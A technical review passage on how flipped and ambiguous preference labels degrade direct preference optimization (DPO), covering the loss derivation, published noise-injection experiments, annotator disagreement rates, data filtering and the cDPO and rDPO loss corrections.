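# Sensitivity of direct preference optimization to flipped and ambiguous preference labels

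## How DPO uses a preference label and what a wrong one does

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model to give answers closer to the ones people prefer. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels come from people and AI systems, and both make mistakes. DPO does not check the labels, so if the worse answer is labelled chosen, training moves the model toward it just as it would have moved the model toward the better one.

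Since 2024, several groups have measured the damage from wrong labels by reversing a known share of labels and training a model on the result. The measured damage depends on what share they reverse, which labels they choose, and, more than one might expect, how they score the trained model.

### From a label to a push on the model

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use the preference pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's answers while keeping its behavior close to what it was at the start. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

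The derivation of DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons. In this model, each answer has a hidden reward, and the probability that the first answer beats the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

The second ingredient is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The two-stage method maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a number called beta (β) sets the size of the penalty. That problem has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales. Turned around, the solution expresses an answer's reward as β times the log of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.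 Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. The difference that remains is the margin:

m = β × ( log( P(chosen) / P_ref(chosen) ) − log( P(rejected) / P_ref(rejected) ) )

P is the probability under the model in training and P_ref the probability under the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(m), which falls as the margin m grows but never reaches zero. The margin is β times the relative shift in log-probability, so a margin of 3 takes a shift of 6 at β = 0.5 and a shift of 30 at β = 0.1.

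Differentiating the loss shows what one label does in one training step. The step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to σ(−m). Take three pairs:

- At m = +3 the model already agrees with the label, and the weight is 0.05.
- At m = 0 the model has no view beyond the reference model's, and the weight is 0.5.
- At m = −3 the model contradicts the label, and the weight is 0.95.

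This weighting makes sense when labels are correct, because it concentrates training on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. With flipped labels, the weighting amplifies the errors. Training normally starts from the reference model, so every margin is zero at first and flipped and correct labels have equal weight. As the model learns the general pattern from the correctly labelled majority, margins on correctly labelled pairs rise and their weights shrink, while margins on flipped pairs fall and their weights grow. A flipped label at m = −3 has about twenty times the weight of a correct label at m = +3. The weight can't exceed 1, which limits the influence of any single flip, but it stays high as long as the model ranks the pair opposite to its label.

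### What random flips do to the target

Suppose the better answer of a pair wins with probability p under honest judgment, and a fault somewhere then reverses each label with probability e, the flip rate. The better answer can end up as chosen in two ways. It won and the label survived, with probability (1 − e)p, or it lost and the label flipped, with probability e(1 − p). Added together:

reported probability = e + (1 − 2e)p

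Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the same model of random flips. (With p below 1, some labels go to the worse answer even at e = 0. Bradley-Terry already allows for those, and e counts the reversals on top of them.)

Averaged over many labels of the same kind, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the reported probability, so the best margin m is the log of the reported odds. The table gives this margin for a clear-cut pair and a close one. A positive margin favours the better answer.

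| Flip rate | Reported probability, p = 0.95 | Best margin | Reported probability, p = 0.55 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 1.82 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Flipping labels at rate e shrinks every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, 1 − 2e, but it shrinks the margins unevenly. At 20% flips, the clear-cut pair keeps 41% of its margin and the close pair keeps 60%. The best margin at that rate can't exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, no matter how obvious the better answer is.

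With fewer than 50% of labels flipped at random, a model with unlimited data that fitted the reported probabilities exactly would still put every pair in the right order, because none of the margins would turn negative. This does not explain why DPO still gets worse.

Part of the answer is the weaker signal itself. The margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and a smaller best margin means a smaller move, in the right direction but with less of the improvement that training was for. (Losses that take the flip rate as an input can undo this shrinkage on average.)

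Real datasets are also finite. Flipping a fraction e of the labels shrinks the signal to 1 − 2e of its original size but leaves the scatter of individual labels about as large, so a model needs more labels to learn the same preference. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for a loss corrected using the known flip rate, the bound on the error grows as 1/(1 − 2e) and the amount of data needed for a given quality as 1/(1 − 2e)². That is 1.6 times the data at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. These are upper bounds under simplifying assumptions about the model, and plain DPO doesn't have the correction, but they explain why one would expect an increase in the flip rate to do far more harm near 50% than near zero.

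Most pairs carry one label, while the reported probability of 0.77 is a property of many similar pairs taken together. If a pair's only label is flipped, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model moves further toward the worse answer. The model averages over labels only to the extent that it learns features that many pairs share. A large network can also fit pairs one by one, and *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites earlier work showing that neural networks are prone to overfit noise in their training data. A single label also cannot show whether a close pair was flipped or simply received the less likely label.

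A comparison in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) appears to show the effect of memorized label errors. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, with 0 to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model's margin agrees with the label. With no training labels flipped, a second pass through the data raised accuracy from 64.7% to 66.7%. The second pass lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 64.8% at 20% flips, and from 65.9% to 65.3% at 30% flips. These drops are under one point across three training runs, so they are only weak evidence.

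### Flipped, ambiguous and patterned labels

A label can be wrong only if one answer in the pair is better. In an ambiguous pair, the answers are about equally good or careful annotators disagree about them, and p is near 0.5. When p = 0.5, the formula gives a reported probability of 0.5 whatever the flip rate, so a reversed label is as random as the original. The harm comes from labeling either answer as better, because the right margin is zero and the label pushes it away from zero in an arbitrary direction.

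Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, separate three cases. Training should reinforce a clean label, reverse a flipped one, and keep the margin small on a tie. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead gives every pair its own flip probability, treats a value of 0.5 as inherent ambiguity, and gives such pairs zero training weight. This merges two situations. A clear-cut pair labeled at random (e = 0.5) and a true tie (p = 0.5) both produce a reported probability of 0.5, so collecting more labels from the same source cannot distinguish them.

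The result about order doesn't hold for patterned flips, whose probability depends on some feature of the pair, such as length, style or topic. If one topic makes up a fifth of the pairs and annotators mislabel 60% of the pairs on that topic, with no errors elsewhere, the overall flip rate is only 12%. Within the topic, though, a pair with p = 0.95 has a reported probability of 0.41 and a best margin of −0.36, so a model that fits the data perfectly ranks the worse answer higher, and more data of the same kind makes this reversal more certain.

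Luo and colleagues describe the same contrast geometrically. In a simple linear model whose features are spread symmetrically, random flips shorten the learned preference vector without changing its direction. Flips that depend on the features can change its direction, even when they affect only a minority of pairs. It is therefore hard to predict the harm from a flip rate without knowing the pattern of the flips.

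### How often real labels disagree

Gao and colleagues compiled noise rates from earlier work and found that they were roughly 20 to 40% of pairs. The rates were 19 to 37% for human labels on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. They were 15% to about 41% for labels from AI systems following written instructions, depending on the dataset, and about 21% to 37% for labels from reward models.

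Newer figures mostly fall in the same range. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled a human-verified dataset without AI help matched 76 to 81% of the original labels, and a language model working alone matched 63 to 75%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used two datasets that had kept every annotator's verdict and found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two expert annotators on a MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. The two MultiPref figures differ because Jha counts "tie" as a label of its own, while Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or at most a slight preference.

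These disagreement rates are not flip rates, because annotators can disagree without either making an error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two annotators judge a pair independently and each prefers the first answer with probability 0.8, they disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, which is in the middle of the published range. They would also disagree 32% of the time if one answer were indisputably correct and each independently missed it 20% of the time, so the disagreement rate alone can't distinguish differences in preference from errors.

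People sometimes disagree even with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their first choices hidden. They picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If each verdict is an independent draw, these two rates correspond to a p of about 0.85 and 0.71. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with the idea that much of the "noise" comes from sincere annotators judging close pairs.

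Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs on which annotators diverged and sorted the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one to a prompt asking whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace. Mistakes in the answers, such as invented facts that some annotators miss, played a part in 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) distinguish annotation error (carelessness, misread instructions, a faulty interface) from legitimate variation in what people value. They complain that the major public datasets erase this difference by keeping one label per pair. That complaint seems right for pairs ranked by taste, but it has less force for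 pairs ranked by factual accuracy, where a dissenting annotator is more often just mistaken.

Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, and AI annotators did so on more than 90%, but systems with similar training can share a bias and agree on the wrong answer. Jha found a large bias of this kind in three AI judges, which reversed their preference on 24 to 45% of pairs when only the order of the two answers changed. Expert and crowd annotators chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs on which each group was unanimous. The rate is probably higher across all pairs, because unanimous pairs tend to be easier.

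Results from experiments with injected flips need to be read with care, because the "clean" starting labels already contain some natural flips. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, reports that a specialized reward model often contradicts the GPT-4-based scores behind UltraFeedback's labels. If natural and injected flips are both random, 1 − 2e for the whole dataset is the product of the values for each kind of flip. With a natural flip rate of 25%, injecting 20% flips gives a total rate of 35%, and the experiment's "0%" point is actually 25%.

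### Why different measures give different curves

Most experiments report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (usually a reward model or another language model) prefers one model's answer to that of a named comparison model. The win rate depends heavily on which comparison model is used. Gao and colleagues compare with the starting model, and DPO still wins more than half the time at 45% noise. This shows that training on the noisy labels was better than not training, but it doesn't show that the bad labels were harmless.

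Comparing a model trained on noisy labels with DPO trained on clean labels shows how much performance the noise took away. Suppose clean DPO beats the starting model on 90% of prompts, and noise halves that advantage in log-odds. The noisy model still beats the starting model on 75% of prompts, which looks like success, but it beats clean DPO on only 25%. Cho and colleagues also compare remedies with plain DPO trained on the same corrupted data. This ranks the remedies fairly, but a remedy's win rate can rise with the noise simply because plain DPO is getting worse.

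Preference accuracy can miss the damage altogether. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, one pass of DPO gave these results:

| Flip rate | Win rate against clean-label DPO | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.8% | 64.7% |
| 10% | 33.6% | 65.5% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 65.7% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 65.9% |

The win rate starts below 50% because the comparison model had two passes through the data. It fell by more than eleven points, while accuracy rose by about one point.

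The earlier arithmetic helps explain this. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, and random flips shrink the margin but mostly leave its sign unchanged. The win rate depends on new answers the model writes, which change with how far training has moved the model. The second pass fits this explanation, since with 30% of labels flipped it raised the win rate from 26.4% to 34.5% even as accuracy fell.

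Another problem with accuracy is that the held-out labels contain natural errors too. If a quarter of them were flipped at random, a model that ordered 80% of the pairs correctly would score 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 65%, and a perfect model would score 75%. Measured differences in accuracy would be half as large as the true differences.

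## Three kinds of injected noise on summarization and dialogue

An experiment on label noise can have a noise-free baseline only if some labels are correct by definition. In an April 2024 study, Gao and colleagues simulated such labels by using a reward model to pick the better answer in each pair and treating its picks as correct. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained a model on the result with DPO. Later papers still cite the study for how much wrong labels reduce performance.

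### A reward model as the truth

Gao and colleagues trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model from Google's T5 family of language models, to summarize Reddit posts (the Reddit TL;DR task) and to write an AI assistant's next reply in a conversation (the Anthropic-Helpful task). For each task, they first fine-tuned T5-Large on example answers to get a starting model. They also trained T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from the same family, on the task's human preference pairs to score answers, and they treated its scores as the true ones.

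The starting model generated eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers randomly grouped into four pairs. The human labels therefore reached DPO only through the reward model. A noise source then labelled the pairs at a flip rate between 5% and 50%, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers ran DPO 5 to 10 times per setting, with β = 0.5, and used T5-XXL as the judge to measure the win rate against the starting model.

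T5-XXL both labels the pairs and judges the results, so labels without injected noise agree perfectly with the judge. These "true" labels are not necessarily the ones people would choose. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a T5-XXL reward model of the same kind, which agreed with human raters on 71.34% of held-out TL;DR pairs.

A model trained on one judge's preferences tends to score higher with that judge than with others. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, trained T5-Large with the DPO loss on similar pairs written by the starting model and labelled by a T5-XXL ranking model, with no added noise. They compared the trained model's answers with the target texts in the datasets. The ranking model preferred the trained model's answers on 88.6% of TL;DR prompts, a separate reward model on 78.1%, and a large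 language model acting as judge on 69.0%. On dialogue the three figures were 85.1%, 58.7% and 39.6%. The whole curve of Gao and colleagues would probably have been lower with an outside judge, so its shape is more informative than its absolute values.

### Where each noise source puts its flips

The random source reverses every label with the same probability. Gao and colleagues use it to stand for careless mistakes.

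The stochastic source models unpredictable human judgment. It labels the better answer as chosen with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference between the answers' true scores and γ is a temperature that sets the noise level. The flip probability is σ(−gap/γ), which is close to one half for near-equal answers and falls as the gap widens. On TL;DR, a temperature of 0.9 flips 20% of the labels overall. At that temperature, the flip probability is 0.44 for a pair with a gap of 0.2 and 0.03 for a pair with a gap of 3.

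The Gaussian source simulates the errors of an imperfect reward model. It adds a normally distributed random error to each answer's score, then labels the answer with the higher new score as chosen. A parameter δ sets the standard deviation of the errors. A label flips only when the errors outweigh the gap between the two scores, so this source also flips close pairs most often.

The table applies the stochastic formula to the temperatures that Gao and colleagues used on TL;DR. With random flips, every entry in a row would equal the overall flip rate.

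| Overall flip rate | Temperature γ | Flip probability, gap 0.2 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 45% | 8.0 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The stochastic and Gaussian sources are nearly the same. The researchers raised γ and δ in small steps until a sample of 1,000 examples had the target share of flips. In their published values, δ is 1.6 to 1.8 times γ at every rate from 5% to 45%, on both tasks. A cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.7γ almost coincides with the σ curve at temperature γ. At 20% flips on TL;DR, δ is 1.55, and the Gaussian source flips a pair with a gap of 0.2 with probability 0.45 and a pair with a gap of 3 with probability 0.03. (This takes δ as the standard deviation of the error in the gap. The paper's formula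 gives that error a variance of 2δ², but the δ listed for 20% would then flip about 25% of the labels.) So the experiment in effect compares two kinds of noise, flips spread evenly and flips concentrated on close pairs.

The published settings are consistent with normally distributed reward gaps, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 on TL;DR and 1.2 on Anthropic-Helpful. If the gaps do follow this distribution, 36% of TL;DR pairs have a gap below 1, and at a 20% flip rate these pairs receive about two-thirds of the stochastic flips. The 16% of pairs with gaps above 3 receive only about 1%.

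In theory, stochastic noise should do less harm than random flips because it is concentrated on close pairs. In the earlier formula, random noise has p = 1 for every pair and e equal to the flip rate, while stochastic noise has e = 0 and a p that depends on the gap. At γ = 1, the stochastic labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as DPO assumes, and on TL;DR this gives a flip rate a little above 20%. Under 20% random flips, DPO's best margin is 1.39 for every pair, whatever the gap. Under 20% stochastic noise, the best margin is 0.22 for a gap of 0.2 and 3.33 for a gap of 3, so it still reflects how much better one answer is.

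### How the win rate falls

The win rate fell as noise increased, for every noise source and on both tasks, and it fell faster at higher flip rates. Below a flip rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above one half at a flip rate of 45% but below it at 50%.

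The paper's abstract mentions only the range where win rate falls fastest, in which a ten-point increase in noise can lower it by 30 points. *When Human Preferences Flip* repeats this figure without the range it holds for. The tests stop at 50% noise, so the figure describes the increase from 40% to 50%, and most published estimates of noise in real labels are below that. By these results, a developer who paid for more careful annotation and cut the flip rate from 30% to 20% would gain less than ten points of win rate.

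The steepening is consistent with the signal shrinking to a fraction 1 − 2e of its original size, where e is the flip rate. This leaves 40% of the signal at a flip rate of 30%, 20% at 40%, and none at 50%.

Comparing against the starting model probably also flattens the early part of the curve, because a model that begins well ahead can lose much of its lead before the starting model beats it on many prompts.

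At 50% noise the labels are random, but DPO still changes the model. A model already fine-tuned on good examples presumably has more ways to get worse than to get better, so arbitrary changes would lower its win rate below one half.

### Whether the kind of noise matters

The theoretical advantage of stochastic noise did not appear in the results. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference among the three noise sources at equal flip rates, and concluded that the outcome depends on the rate of noise rather than its type.

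Taken at face value, this means a flip on a close pair does about as much harm as a flip on an average pair. That is odd, because swapping two nearly equal answers barely misstates their quality. DPO could still behave this way because its loss contains the label but not the gap, so at the start of training a flipped pair with a gap of 0.2 has the same weight as one with a gap of 3. The win rate also counts a small improvement as a full win, so a model scores higher if it learns the fine distinctions in close pairs.

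However, the agreement among the three curves is weaker evidence for equal harm than it seems. The stochastic and Gaussian sources are so similar that their curves had to agree. The remaining comparison is between random flips and flips on close pairs, but these two kinds of noise become similar at high rates, where the harm is largest. At an overall rate of 45%, the stochastic source flips a pair with a gap of 3 with probability 0.41, close to the 0.45 for random flips. At 5% or 10%, the two kinds of noise fall on very different pairs, but the win rate has dropped so little that even a large relative difference in harm would amount to a few points.

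Differences of a few points are hard to detect with 5 to 10 runs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.24 standard deviations to either side of the mean with five runs, and 0.72 with ten. If the win rate had a standard deviation of two points across runs, the five-run interval would be about ±2.5 points. So the experiment makes it unlikely that flips on close pairs are harmless, but they could be, say, a third less harmful than random flips without a detectable difference in the results.

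It also leaves out the kinds of noise most likely to break the rule. None of the three sources concentrates flips on clear-cut pairs or ties them to a feature such as length. The Gaussian source draws a fresh, independent error for each answer, whereas a real reward model may consistently overrate long or confident answers. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment where the type of noise clearly mattered. On Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO's preference accuracy was 63.3% with no flips. At the lowest flip rate tested, it was 62.3% with random flips but 51.7% with flips that depended on length.

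T5-Large is also small by current standards, and a larger model may memorize individual flipped labels more easily. Gao and colleagues expected their findings to apply to other language models and training methods, but did not test this.

### Regularization and filtering

The same study tested stronger regularization as one way to limit the damage. Regularization holds the model back so that it can't fit every label. The researchers separately increased β and dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Neither change helped. A larger β sometimes lowered the win rate, for example with random and stochastic noise on TL;DR, and more dropout lowered it significantly.

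A larger β fails because it keeps the model closer to where it started, which limits what the model learns from correct labels as well as from flipped ones. The starting value of 0.5 may already have been too strict for this model. Liu and colleagues also trained T5-Large on TL;DR, but without added noise, and tried 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 as the corresponding coefficient in the loss. The highest win rate came from 0.05.

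The other remedy was confidence filtering, which discards pairs whose answers are too close in score. Gao and colleagues defined a pair's confidence as σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the answers' true scores, and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 keeps everything, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps pairs with a gap above 1.39. They did not replace the discarded pairs, so filtering improved the labels but reduced the amount of data.

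Filtering at a threshold of 0.8 significantly raised the win rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise, at every flip rate and on both tasks, even though it removed more than half of the pairs. Filtering did not help with random flips. A threshold of 0.99 left so little data that the win rate fell under all three kinds of noise.

The difference arises because temperature-based flips are concentrated among close pairs, which the filter removes. At a temperature of 0.9, every pair that passes a threshold of 0.8 has a flip probability below 0.18. With the gap distribution estimated above, filtering lowers the flip rate from 20% to about 7%. Random flips are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones, so filtering by gap alone doesn't change their rate.

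This contrast says more about close pairs than the comparison of the three curves does. Filtering changes two things at once, since it removes flips and also leaves training pairs that are further apart. If wider gaps alone raised the win rate, filtering should have helped with random flips too, because the filter widens the gaps in exactly the same way there. It did not, which suggests that the benefit came from removing flipped labels on close pairs, and hence that those flips had been doing real damage. (How close pairs affect training when nobody has added noise is a separate matter.)

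Filtering may work less well in practice, because the filter here used the true reward model. Anyone who had that model could simply correct every flipped label. A developer has only an approximate reward model, possibly the one that produced the labels. If its errors were independent, as in the Gaussian source, using it would make little difference. At a 20% flip rate on TL;DR, by the same estimate, a pair with a *measured* gap of 1.39 would have a flip probability of about 0.23, against 0.19 for a pair with a true gap of that size. But if the reward model overrates long answers, it will mislabel some pairs and give them wide measured gaps, so a filter based on its scores will keep them.

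In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data without access to the true labels. They tested each by training Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with DPO on four public datasets. They injected no noise, so the only faults to find were those already in the datasets.

Two of the methods closely resemble confidence filtering. In one, eight reward models trained on the dataset score each pair, and the developer removes the 10 to 40% of pairs with the smallest average lead for the chosen answer over the rejected one. This lead can be negative, so the method removes pairs in which the rejected answer scored higher on average, as well as close pairs. In the other, the developer removes a pair if more than half of six public reward models score the rejected answer higher. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained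 models' answers.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Removal by reward gap | Removal by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 |

Removing data by reward gap made little difference on HelpSteer2 and lowered the score on UltraFeedback, even though Yeh and Li reported the best-performing removal share for each dataset. Majority voting raised the score on all four datasets. One likely reason is that the six voting models were trained elsewhere and don't share the errors of the dataset they are checking, whereas reward models trained on flipped labels learn some of the flips. The scores can't confirm this because nobody knows which labels in these datasets were wrong.

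Cho and colleagues object to filtering because it discards flipped pairs that could be corrected and used. But when Yeh and Li simply reversed the labels flagged by the majority vote, instead of removing those pairs, the score on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 3.18, about half of what the uncleaned data gave. They read 50 of the pairs flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from, so reversing the label doesn't help. In addition, some of the flagged labels were already correct. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, no method could undo flips on close pairs.

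## Random label swaps on larger models and corrections for a known flip rate

Filtering by score gap does not remove random flips, so a developer who expects them has to rely on DPO's tolerance of flipped labels or change the loss. Newer experiments measure that tolerance, mostly on models larger than T5-Large, and some also test losses that take the flip rate as an input.

### How far performance falls

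The most recent curve, from October 2026, comes from Luo and colleagues. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open Alibaba model that others had already fine-tuned on chat conversations. They trained it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They did three runs at each flip rate, each making two passes over the 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs at β = 0.01. A reward model then compared the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO for two passes on the unflipped labels.

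Clean-label DPO has a win rate of 50.0% by construction. The win rate fell to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. The last drop looks steeper than the others, but with three runs per point the difference could easily be chance.

Three studies from 2024 provide earlier results for comparison. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B at β = 0.1 on Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with an AI assistant. They measured preference accuracy at flip rates up to 40%. At the lowest and highest rates, they also had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those labelled "chosen" in the dataset.

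In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues (2024) used Plasma Plan, a task in which the model lists the steps toward an everyday goal such as seeing a movie. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on about 60,000 pairs at β = 0.1, with one run per setting. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, labelled the training pairs, wrote the reference plans, and judged the trained model's plans against them.

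Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true labels for 10,000 training pairs, and the researchers flipped 40% of those labels.

| Study | Model and data | Measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | Win rate against clean-label DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
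| Luo and colleagues | Same | Preference accuracy | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, Anthropic HH | Preference accuracy | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | Same | Win rate against the dataset's chosen answers | 54.4 | – | – | – | 49.0 |
| Furuta and colleagues | PaLM 2-XS, Plasma Plan | Win rate against PaLM 2-L | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 | – |
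| Chowdhury and colleagues | GPT-2 Large, IMDb | Average sentiment score (× 100) | 99 | – | – | – | 88 |

### Why the slopes differ

With 30% of labels flipped, the win rate fell by 15.5 points in the experiment by Luo and colleagues and by 3.6 points in that by Furuta and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from the choice of opponent. Applying the Bradley-Terry model to whole models puts the win rates on a rough common scale. This involves taking the difference between the log-odds of the clean and noisy models' win rates against the same opponent, then converting it back into a win rate between the two.

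By this estimate, the PaLM model trained with 30% flips would beat the version trained on clean labels on about 44% of prompts, and the Pythia model trained with 40% flips would beat its clean-label version on about 45%. Luo and colleagues measured 34.5% at 30% flips, so their curve is still by far the steepest.

A fixed training budget probably explains some of the rest, because flipped labels partly cancel correct ones and slow the model's movement toward the better answers from the first step. When Wu and colleagues flipped 10% or 30% of the labels on IMDb, GPT-2 Large moved away from the reference model more slowly over one pass.

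Luo and colleagues stopped every run after 621 updates, so a slowed model stayed behind. Furuta and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 200 steps. They took the last four copies saved before the answers outgrew the length limit and kept the one the judge scored highest, so a slowed model had a chance to catch up.

The value of β matters for the same reason. Reaching a given margin takes a shift in log-probability ten times as large at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.1. With the smaller β, and with LoRA limiting what the model could change, most margins probably stayed well short of their best values. The win rate then mainly reflects how far training has moved the model from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also had a third as many pairs as Furuta and colleagues and about a ninth as many as Wu and colleagues, and random variation in the labels does more harm when there are fewer of them.

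(Lowering β is no remedy in itself. Wu and colleagues tried it on IMDb with 40% flips and could not get back to the clean-label result.)

After two passes, raising the flip rate from 0% to 30% lowered preference accuracy by only 1.4 points on UltraFeedback but by 5.1 points on Anthropic HH, where a 40% flip rate lowered it by 8.4 points. The model must have put more pairs in the wrong order on Anthropic HH, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin and slower movement alone would not lower it this way.

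Natural labeling errors are one possible reason. If a quarter of the original Anthropic HH labels are wrong at random, flipping 40% of all the labels at random brings the share of wrong labels to 45%, which leaves a tenth of the signal. The same errors in the test labels would make the fall look smaller than it is, so the measured fall from 63.6% to 55.2% would correspond to a true fall from about 77% to 60%. But the one-quarter figure is an assumption, and UltraFeedback has natural errors too.

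The experiments differ in too many ways to show whether larger models are more or less sensitive to flipped labels. None varied model size while holding the data, the measure and the training budget fixed.

### Two corrections from the same two losses

If the flip rate e is known, a developer can build it into the loss. The two standard corrections both use L(m), the DPO loss on a pair with margin m, and L(−m), the loss on the same pair with its label reversed.

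Label smoothing, or conservative DPO (cDPO), takes a weighted average of the two. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed it in 2023:

cDPO loss = (1 − e) L(m) + e L(−m)

The loss gives the reversed label a weight of e because the reported label has probability e of being wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, which is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the reported label after allowing for flips.

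Their own correction, robust DPO (rDPO), starts from a requirement. They want a loss f that, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on the true label. If the true margin is m, the label survives with probability 1 − e and flips with probability e, so f has to satisfy

(1 − e) f(m) + e f(−m) = L(m)

The same must hold with the two answers exchanged:

(1 − e) f(−m) + e f(m) = L(−m)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. The f(−m) terms cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, which leaves

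rDPO loss = [ (1 − e) L(m) − e L(−m) ] / (1 − 2e)

The only structural difference from cDPO is the minus sign, and it reverses the effect. Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, both losses simplify:

- cDPO loss = L(m) + e × m
- rDPO loss = L(m) − e/(1 − 2e) × m

So cDPO adds a penalty on the margin to the ordinary DPO loss, and rDPO adds a reward for it.

The table covers a pair in which one answer is certainly better, with a flip rate of 20% and a model that already favours the better answer by a margin of 1. It gives the loss and the weight of the training step when the label is correct and when it is flipped. The net push toward the better answer is 0.8 times the weight for the correct label minus 0.2 times the weight for the flipped label.

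| Loss function | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Average loss | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| cDPO | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| rDPO | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

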